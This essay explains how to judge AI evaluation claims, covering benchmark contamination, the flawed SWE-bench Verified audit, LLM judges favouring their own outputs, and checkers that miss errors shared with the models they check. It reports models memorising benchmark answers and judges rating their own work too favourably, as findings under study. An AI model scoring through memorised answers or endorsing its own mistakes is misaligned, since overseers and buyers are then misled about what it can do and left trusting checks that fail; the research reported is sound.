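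score = loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly a test depends on an ability. The researcher observes only the scores of many test takers on many tests and estimates everything else from the correlations between those scores.

Bigger language models do better on almost everything, so a statistical method that looks for what the tests have in common may just measure model size. In an earlier study, Ilić and Gignac reported a general factor in language models that they named "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns suspects it was largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists have a different method that takes size into account but makes no allowance for error, so it treats the quirks of a particular test, such as odd phrasing, as part of a model's ability.

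The thesis combines the two approaches. Size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with room for error:

size → abilities → scores

Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, so size explains some of the agreement between tests, but much of it remains.

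The second step was to adjust the scores for guessing, since a model that picks at random still gets half of the two-option questions right. The scores were also adjusted because they tend to rise with model size along an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line.

Kearns then fitted models with five abilities. In the plain psychological model, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. In the combined model, three substantial abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mostly involves counting and simple parsing, and the second covers logic, sarcasm and common sense. The third involves following many steps in order and appears mainly in the largest AI models.

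Finally, Kearns hid the scores on one set of questions, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict how the best fifth of models would do on the hidden set. Repeating this for all 19 sets gave an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the computer scientists' method and 3.56 for model size alone.

The thesis's results don't quite support Kearns's conclusion that including size exposes the single general ability as an illusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size found almost the same three abilities, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so they seem to come mostly from the curve. The three abilities also still correlate with size. The combined model's improvement over the computer scientists' method is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single set of questions. Its improvement over size alone is more convincing, since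 it did better on all 19 sets.

The thesis still gives buyers a good reason to look at more than one score. If a model does well on a medical test and equally well on law, chess and trivia, the medical score is mainly evidence that the model is strong in general, which is useful to know, but not that it is especially suited to medicine. To judge that, buyers can check whether the model does better or worse on medicine than its other scores would predict.

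### How a model can score well without the ability

The best-known way a test can fail to measure the needed ability is contamination, where test questions or answers end up in the training data. This can happen even when developers act in good faith, because popular benchmarks get copied across the internet. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a mild case. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for its stated purpose but note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems. Some of the original score probably came from memorization.

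Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it. If they try hundreds of ideas and keep those that raise the score, they select methods suited to that test.

Shortcuts are harder to spot. A model may have learned some feature of the questions that usually goes with the right answer. Kearns cites several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes, such as a paraphrase or different names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed performance. Different names wouldn't affect someone who can do the arithmetic. A buyer can check for shortcuts without any statistics, by changing details that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answers change.

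A model can get multiple-choice questions right without knowing the answers. A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score about 70%. If it can also rule out two wrong options on every question it doesn't know, it will score about 80%. A model working from a family doctor's letter doesn't get this help, because the letter doesn't list possible answers.

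The scoring can also be flawed. In the ImageNet benchmark, a model makes five guesses at the main object in a photograph and gets full marks if one of them matches the official label. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photo labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is marked correct, but one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, even though all of its guesses are plausible for a photo of a dog in a street.

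Errors in an answer key usually lower the score of a model that has the ability being tested, but raise the score of one that has memorised the key. A near-perfect score on a test with known errors is therefore a sign of memorisation. Something like this happened with the best-known test of AI programming.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a change. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, and the change counts as correct if it passes all of them. OpenAI published this set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those with obvious faults.

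In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

Some of the tests required details that were not in the description. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a programmer who solved the problem properly but chose another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

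A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. By then, a higher score could easily mean that a model had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting whose exact name the problem description didn't include, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's later releases.

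OpenAI then had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, instead. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the newer test's public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible partly because some tasks check too little of the code to catch an incomplete fix.

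OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits. But it built SWE-bench Verified and still recommended a replacement with this many faults, so a hospital buying software shouldn't expect to find such faults by reading a vendor's summary.

### Asking the maintainers

Even a sound set of tests can leave out much of what a programmer has to do. The people who maintain an open-source project also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features unchanged. Programmers call a proposed change a pull request, or PR, and accepting it is called merging.

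For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed 47 of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

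The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, which shows that expert judgement is a noisy reference standard, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated score. Some rejections were about style, but in others the change broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

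METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and current models are far stronger. The finding that should last is that code can pass the tests without being acceptable to a maintainer, and that people had been citing test results as if they showed a maintainer would accept the code.

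METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how reliable the tests are. When maintainers in METR's check reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected one for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI found faults in most of the problems it audited, but it had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have bad tests. METR's check was small and could have missed unfair tests, because a change that fails an unfair test may also be bad. I would trust OpenAI on the hardest problems and METR on typical ones.

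FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, addresses the maintainers' question directly. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how changes are graded, using hidden tests and a maintainer-written rubric that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's conventions.

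For a company deciding whether to let AI change its software without review, FrontierCode is a closer proxy than SWE-bench Verified was, but it is still a proxy. Its rubric is a written version of the maintainers' judgement, which seems to vary, given METR's 68% figure. Epoch AI's assessment, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the older test "Flawed", but Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 only "Not enough info".

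### What a flawed test is still good for

Benchmark scores still have some value. In Kearns's data, models that did well on one set of questions usually did well on the others, despite the mix of questions. That would be hard to explain if each test were mostly noise or memorised answers. METR also says that benchmarks carry information and that people can use them to compare models.

The strongest evidence comes from ImageNet, despite its many faults. Of its 1,000 categories, 120 are dog breeds, and about a fifth of its pictures could reasonably have more than one label. When researchers built a new version by following the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores indicate which models are better at image classification in general,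 but not a model's error rate on it.

Rankings need enough data, though. Freiesleben and Zezulka also examine a contest in which 160 teams tried to use a survey of about 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. All the models predicted poorly. When researchers resampled the test data for school grades, a different model came first more than half the time.

So a ranking on a large, reasonably sound test can help the hospital choose which of two systems to try, but it can't settle whether to leave the routine letters unread. For that, the hospital needs to know how often the better system misses a compressed nerve, and on ImageNet the error rates changed with new pictures even though the ranking held.

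## When a model grades work it produced itself

To find out how often a system misses a compressed nerve, someone has to mark its answers. A vendor may leave this to an LLM judge, which is sometimes the same model that sorted the letters or a closely related one.

One way a model grades its own work is self-review, where the software uses a model to mark a letter as routine, then prompts the same model to check that decision. A model that overlooked the word "numbness" may well overlook it again, so its approval adds little.

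In family grading, a model grades another copy of itself or a model from the same family, usually one with the same developer and similar training. This mainly distorts comparisons. If the judge gives higher scores to its own family's writing style, a product built on that family will outscore a rival whose answers are just as good.

In company grading, a company has its own model grade its own product. This is usually family grading too, but the company also chooses the judge, writes its instructions and decides which results to publish, so a neutral judge would fix only part of the problem.

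### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, higher than the quality warrants. The simplest test is a pairwise comparison, in which the model judges two answers to the same question, one of them its own, and picks the better one. Many judges also favour either the first or the second answer because of its position, so researchers usually ask twice with the order swapped.

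A model that mostly votes for itself isn't necessarily biased, since a strong model may be right to pick its own answer. Researchers therefore need an independent verdict on which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias like this:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which its own answer is better

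Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of answers, each including one of its own, and doctors say the model's answer is better in 70 of them. The model picks its own answer 80 times, in 63 of those 70 pairs and in 17 of the other 30. Its bias is 80 − 70 = 10 percentage points. This is the net of the 17 pairs in which it wrongly picked its own answer and the 7 in which it wrongly picked the other one.

Even the 17 unearned votes may have little to do with authorship, because a model that got a question wrong is likely to judge that question poorly, whoever wrote the answers. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the replacement in 15 of the 30 pairs, only 2 of the 17 unearned votes are due to the answer being its own.

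Researchers can also use ratings. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted independent rating from the rating that the judge gives its own answer. If no trusted rating exists, researchers can keep the answer fixed and change the judge, as Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did with rankings:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

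First place is rank 1, so a positive result means that the model placed its answer higher than the others did.

### Does the preference survive a control for quality?

In the standard early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. If both judges were accurate and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to Llama 2's in 60% of comparisons, Llama 2 would prefer its own in the other 40%. Instead, the two shares added up to more than 100% for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own work. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those by people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose or fell too.

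But guessing can also push the total above 100%. If GPT-4's summaries were better 80% of the time, and GPT-4 judged correctly while Llama 2 guessed, GPT-4 would pick its own summaries 80% of the time and Llama 2 would pick its own 50% of the time, for a total of 130%. Llama 2 seemed close to guessing, because it reversed 89% of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

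Self-grading is easier to test on mathematics, factual questions and code, because a program can check the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models judge their own answers against those of seven others. In maths pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, was right about 97% of the time when it picked its own answer.

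But when the model's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. The 97% might satisfy a developer choosing a judge for a general comparison, but a hospital that wants the model to catch its own mistakes should worry about the 86%, since the check exists for cases where the model is wrong.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments, including both of these, with their control. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded what the control predicted. The rest was mostly poor judgement on hard questions. GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own inferior news summary than another model's inferior summary. But about half of the individual results remained statistically significant, and the researchers do not dispute that self-preference exists. The models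 were mostly old, and some results rest on few cases, such as 20 maths problems for Qwen2.5-72B.

Newer studies also conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality, although the judges varied a lot. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in all eight models they tested, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that US doctors had asked at work, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them.

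On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The gap was 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model and 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures imply that Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other seven models ranked them at about 4.7. A hospital that used only Sol as a judge would therefore think Sol was among the best models for these questions, even though the other seven judges' rankings would make it average.

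OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite. The 99.2% figure in Utah also came from a GPT-4 judge.

A model's ratings can hide a preference for its own answers that shows up in its rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, rated its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked its own answer above 94% of the competing answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99% of competitors, but this was mostly deserved, since the other judges also ranked it first overall.

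Ansari and colleagues published before they had finished checking the rankings against doctors' judgements, so Sol may have been right about its answers and the other seven wrong. Some of the gap also has an innocent explanation. If a model has learned that a certain drug is the best treatment, it will recommend that drug and give high marks to an answer that recommends it.

That may be why the studies seem to conflict. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether authorship itself changes the verdict, while Ansari and colleagues ask whether the choice of judge does. Someone buying software should care more about the choice of judge, because an inflated score is equally misleading whether it comes from a preference for familiar phrasing or from an error the writer and judge share.

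### Why a second check can miss the same errors

A judge without any self-preference can still be a poor check if it fails on the same cases as the model it is checking. Suppose the hospital's software gets 5% of letters wrong, and the vendor adds a checker that misses 20% of errors. If that rate applies to the software's errors too, then:

errors left = 5% × 20% = 1%

But the vendor may have measured the 20% on errors from many different systems. If the checker was trained much like the hospital's software, it might miss 70% of the errors that this software makes:

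errors left = 5% × 70% = 3.5%

The vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy and a checker that catches 80% of errors. A buyer who combined the two figures would expect 99% accuracy and get 96.5%, which is 350 errors in 10,000 letters instead of 100.

A miss rate of 70% is realistic for some models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six open models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. This was partly because they were poor checkers in general, wrong about half the time overall. All six also accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a model that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

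More rounds of checking barely helped. Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds using their own feedback. Depending on the dataset, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, while 67% to 96% were still wrong after the models had approved them. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time.

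These models have roughly four to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a leading model would probably do much better. But the reason for the failure applies to larger models too. To check whether a scan shows a tumour, a model has to read the scan again, whereas checking a sum can be easier than working it out.

Using a different model as the checker may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

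*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%, for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to work out how much a panel of judges is worth:

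effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) values a unanimous panel of ten at about 3.5 votes.

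Choosing a checker from a different model family reduces shared errors only modestly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families, on a mix of fairly easy tests. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two judges from different families both got 124 claims wrong and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Two judges of different sizes from one family made less similar errors than the cross-family pair.

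All 67 models in Chen's study failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no system that picks among those models' answers can get these right. The answer key could be wrong on a few of the 17, but a buyer would need a human mathematician to find out.

The best counter-evidence comes from longer tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of research reports and code. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the code. Each model tended to make its own kinds of errors. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements.

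This doesn't necessarily contradict the 60% that Kim and colleagues found. Their figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, and it doesn't show how many of those there were. The hospital instead needs to know what share of its own software's errors the checker misses. Jin and colleagues come closest to measuring that, but the hospital would still have to measure it for its own pair of models.

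### Job applications

Many applicants now write their CVs with a language model, and many employers use one to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when both use the same model. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common, had several models write their own versions, and asked the models to choose between the versions.

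With quality controlled, the main commercial and open models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards CVs they had written over human-written ones. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Results were mixed when models compared their own CVs with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own CVs over Llama's, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

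A newer experiment with cover letters found a much smaller effect. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the judge also saw the candidate's CV, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. By comparison, when judging CVs alone, the models scored well-matched candidates about 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones.

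Small differences can still keep people from getting interviews. In the worst pairing of models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker candidates whose letters came from a model the judge scored higher. Self-preference accounts for only part of this, because judges also broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters. Every judge tended to mark down letters from two small free models that run on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues traced most of the pattern to style, such as readability and how closely a letter echoed the job advertisement.

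The two studies are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues compared AI writing with human writing and found a large effect, while every letter in the later experiment came from a model. An applicant who writes without AI may therefore be at a greater disadvantage than one who uses a different model from the one grading the letter. Neither study shows whether the candidates a model prefers would be better at the job.

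### Code review

Software teams increasingly have one AI model write code and another review it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the judging model sometimes had to choose between its own faulty program and another model's working one. In those cases, the larger models picked their own program roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

Most of the self-preference measured on objective tasks such as coding probably has little to do with authorship, since the control that Roytburg and colleagues used removed about nine-tenths of it. The judge usually missed the bug. A model that can't write a correct program is still a bad choice to review its own attempt.

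Running the code against tests is a better check, because the result doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. But if the same model also writes the tests, any misunderstanding of what the customer wanted can end up in both the code and the tests. A team can reduce that risk by having a person write, or at least read, the tests for the most important behaviour.

### The medical agent MIRA

MIRA is a medical agent that works through emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs and makes a diagnosis. Its developers compared it with doctors on cases from real hospital records and published the results in Nature in 2026. MIRA ran on GPT-4o, and judges also based on GPT-4o graded several of the main results.

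A referee objected in the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* that the AI judges might rate MIRA's answers more favourably because the phrasing and reasoning resembled their own. The developers had reported a human check of only the judge for diagnoses. The referee asked them either to have board-certified doctors re-score 10% to 20% of the other cases or to use a model from another company as the judge.

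MIRA's developers replied that a board-certified physician had reviewed samples from every step that used an LLM judge, and that agreement was very high. A surgeon agreed completely with the judge that matched surgical procedures. The developers chose these doctors. The paper's supplement has separate comparisons for diagnoses, medication, procedures and adherence to guidelines. The developers also pointed out that many results, such as which laboratory tests MIRA ordered, came from exact matching without an LLM judge.

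Their most useful finding is that the judges' errors showed no tendency to favour either MIRA or the doctors. Agreement alone would not have established this, because a judge that agrees with a physician on 95% of cases could still create a false five-point lead if all its errors favoured MIRA. The referee accepted the reply and later described the judges as validated. That seems reasonable, although the developers never tried a judge from another company.

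The scoring rule was also a problem. In the first version, MIRA matched 94.6% of patients' existing medication and the doctors only 5.1%. The main reason was that MIRA had instructions to list every drug, while doctors often wrote "continue home meds", which the rule counted as no match. An impartial judge applying the same rule would have produced the same gap. The developers changed the rule after the referee complained, and report that MIRA was still more reliable at this task.

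### Anthropic's estimate of Claude's research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which belong to the same family as the system whose contribution they rate. The company also has a commercial interest in the result.

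The growth is more convincing than the 26% figure. If the ratings were too generous by the same factor in both months, the 26% would be too high, but the figure would still have risen. Bias could explain the whole rise only if it had grown enormously in six months. Anyone who wants to cite the 26% as a reason to hand research decisions to Claude would need outside researchers to rate a random sample of the same work.

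### Remedies and their limits

Hiding the author's name is easy and can change how a model grades. On one of the two sets of news articles in the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false. But hiding the name doesn't remove a preference for a style. Ansari and colleagues hid the names throughout their main test and still found the gap of 1.22 places. When they revealed the names, the gap shrank by 0.09 places.

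Xu and colleagues reduced the judge's bias against human CVs by telling it to ignore where a CV came from and, separately, by combining its vote with those of smaller models. The reductions ranged from 17% to 63%, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues found that letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced undeserved votes, but Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for judge quality, found the benefit inconsistent.

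Using a judge from another model family works well against self-preference but does little about errors the models share. Such a judge would have stopped Sol from ranking its own answers near the top, but *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports no clear gain from an auditor of another family. A neutral judge can also be hard to find when the products being compared run on models from all the large developers. In that case the evaluator can use several judges and publish each one's results separately, as Ansari and colleagues recommend. If the results differ widely, the buyer can see that the ranking depends on which judge was used.

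The strongest check doesn't depend on a model's opinion. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program verifies every step regardless of which model wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

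Few decisions about patients or job applicants can be checked like that, but parts of them can. The hospital can compare the software's answers with what scans later found. Jin and colleagues got some of the benefit without an outside answer. They turned a broad question, such as whether a diagnosis is right, into a narrow one about what the image shows, and had the model answer it without seeing the proposed diagnosis. This cut the rate of accepting wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative they tried.

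For everything else, people need to check a random sample that includes cases the judge approved. If doctors see only the letters that the checker flags, they will never find the errors it missed. In the invented example, a doctor who reads 200 randomly chosen approved letters should find about 2 errors if the checker misses 20% of the software's errors, and about 7 if it misses 70%. Chance could hide that difference, so a larger sample would be better.

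The doctor should mark each letter before seeing the software's answer or the judge's verdict. If the hospital is comparing two products, it should also count which product each of the judge's mistakes favours. Kim and colleagues advise repeating this kind of calibration for each combination of judge and model, so a vendor that replaces either one needs a new audit.

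## Estimating errors in the setting where the system will work

Once doctors have checked the marking, the hospital has error rates it can trust for the test cases. It still needs to estimate how many mistakes to expect in its own letters, of which there are about 12,000 a year. Some short formulas give a first estimate, but each depends on assumptions that are often wrong.

### Base rates

To estimate the errors, the hospital needs two rates from the test. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the system flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The vendor's 94% combines the two, so the hospital has to ask for each separately. The hospital also needs the base rate, which is how common the emergency is among the letters it receives.

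Suppose both rates are 95% and 1% of the letters concern a compressed nerve. Of the 120 emergencies in a year, the software flags 114 and misses 6. It also flags 5% of the other 11,880 letters, which is 594 false alarms. So only 114 of its 708 alarms are true, or about 16%. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

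= (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

The top line counts the true alarms, and the bottom line adds the false ones. Most of the alarms are false because the software has 99 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as a true one. If half the cases in the vendor's test were emergencies, 95% of the same software's alarms in that test would be true.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what the hospital does after each alarm. Having a nurse spend two minutes reading each flagged letter would be well worth the time, but if every alarm leads to a scan, the hospital pays for 594 unnecessary scans.

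The software is right much more often when it marks a letter routine. Of the 11,292 letters it marks this way, 99.95% are routine. But a program that never flagged a letter would score 99% on this measure, because 99% of all the letters are routine.

### What a small test can rule out

A vendor may report no errors at all in 500 cases. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that errs occasionally can get through 500 cases by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

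(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

If a system makes no errors in a large test of n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 500 cases, that limit is 0.6%, or 600 errors in 100,000 decisions. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 600.

Only the emergencies in the test help estimate how often the software misses them. If the 500 cases include six patients with a compressed nerve and the software catches all six, it could still be missing up to 39% of such patients. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. At a base rate of 1%, the hospital would have to review about 5,900 ordinary letters to find that many.

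Published test results can also have wide margins of error. METR (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 38% of a set of software tasks, plus or minus 19 percentage points, so anyone relying on that figure had to allow for a pass rate between 19% and 57%.

These limits also hold only if the test cases are a random, independent sample of the cases the system will handle. Fifty letters from one careful family doctor give the hospital little evidence about the system's errors on other doctors' letters. Adding more letters from the same doctor would make the estimate more precise but no more representative.

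### Long tasks

An AI agent that books scans or writes software takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability r, and the steps are independent, then:

chance that all n steps succeed = rⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. The chance drops below one half after 69 steps. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, the agent needs to be about 99.99% reliable at each step.

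Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps often gives too pessimistic an estimate, because agents can notice a mistake and go back. If the agent repairs four out of five mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to 82%. Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands the job may get dozens of steps wrong in one task and none in the next, so it completes more tasks than this formula predicts.

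One alternative is to measure whole tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. If a constant risk of failure per minute explained that result, o3 would succeed on about 80% of 35-minute tasks and 25% of tasks twice as long as its horizon. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

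### Subgroups that an average hides

These formulas assume that rates measured on the test hold in the new setting. The rates may not hold if the mix of cases differs, information is missing, an average hides a subgroup on which the model performs poorly, practice changes over time, or someone alters the software around the model.

Case mix and subgroups share some arithmetic, since an overall rate is a weighted average:

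overall rate = (share of group A × rate in group A) + (share of group B × rate in group B)

Suppose the software catches 97% of emergencies when the letter mentions every relevant symptom and 77% when the letter leaves something out. If 10% of the emergencies in the test have incomplete letters, its sensitivity in the test is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. If half of the emergencies at the hospital have incomplete letters, its sensitivity there is 87%.

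The collapsed-lung system that Guha and colleagues cite had the same weakness. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set according to whether the patient had a drain.

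The model's ROC AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated patients are in far more danger, but about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, which raised the overall figure to 0.87.

A model with a near-perfect overall score can still do worse on some types of case. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also checked a hip-fracture model with an ROC AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all the fractures and, at those rates, more than half of the misses.

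Looking through the errors, as the radiologist did, is probably the most practical method for a buyer. The reviewer doesn't have to predict which groups will do badly, but can overlook a rare one. An expert can instead label likely subgroups in advance, which is slow and only covers the groups the expert thinks of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also had a program sort cases into clusters. This clustering worked for chest drains, which appeared in 17% of one high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one, but found little of use in a set of bone X-rays.

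Breaking results down by age and sex is worthwhile but can miss the cause of a difference. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a gap between men and women in how well a model detected collapsed lungs came largely from chest drains, which were more common in one sex than the other. When drains were balanced, the gap was no longer significant. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that subgroup comparisons like these can't detect failures caused by image features that nobody recorded.

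*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse on particular diagnoses in newer models that process both images and text. It also notes that the labels in the chest X-ray collection came from written reports rather than a check of each image, which is a reason for caution about the older figures.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

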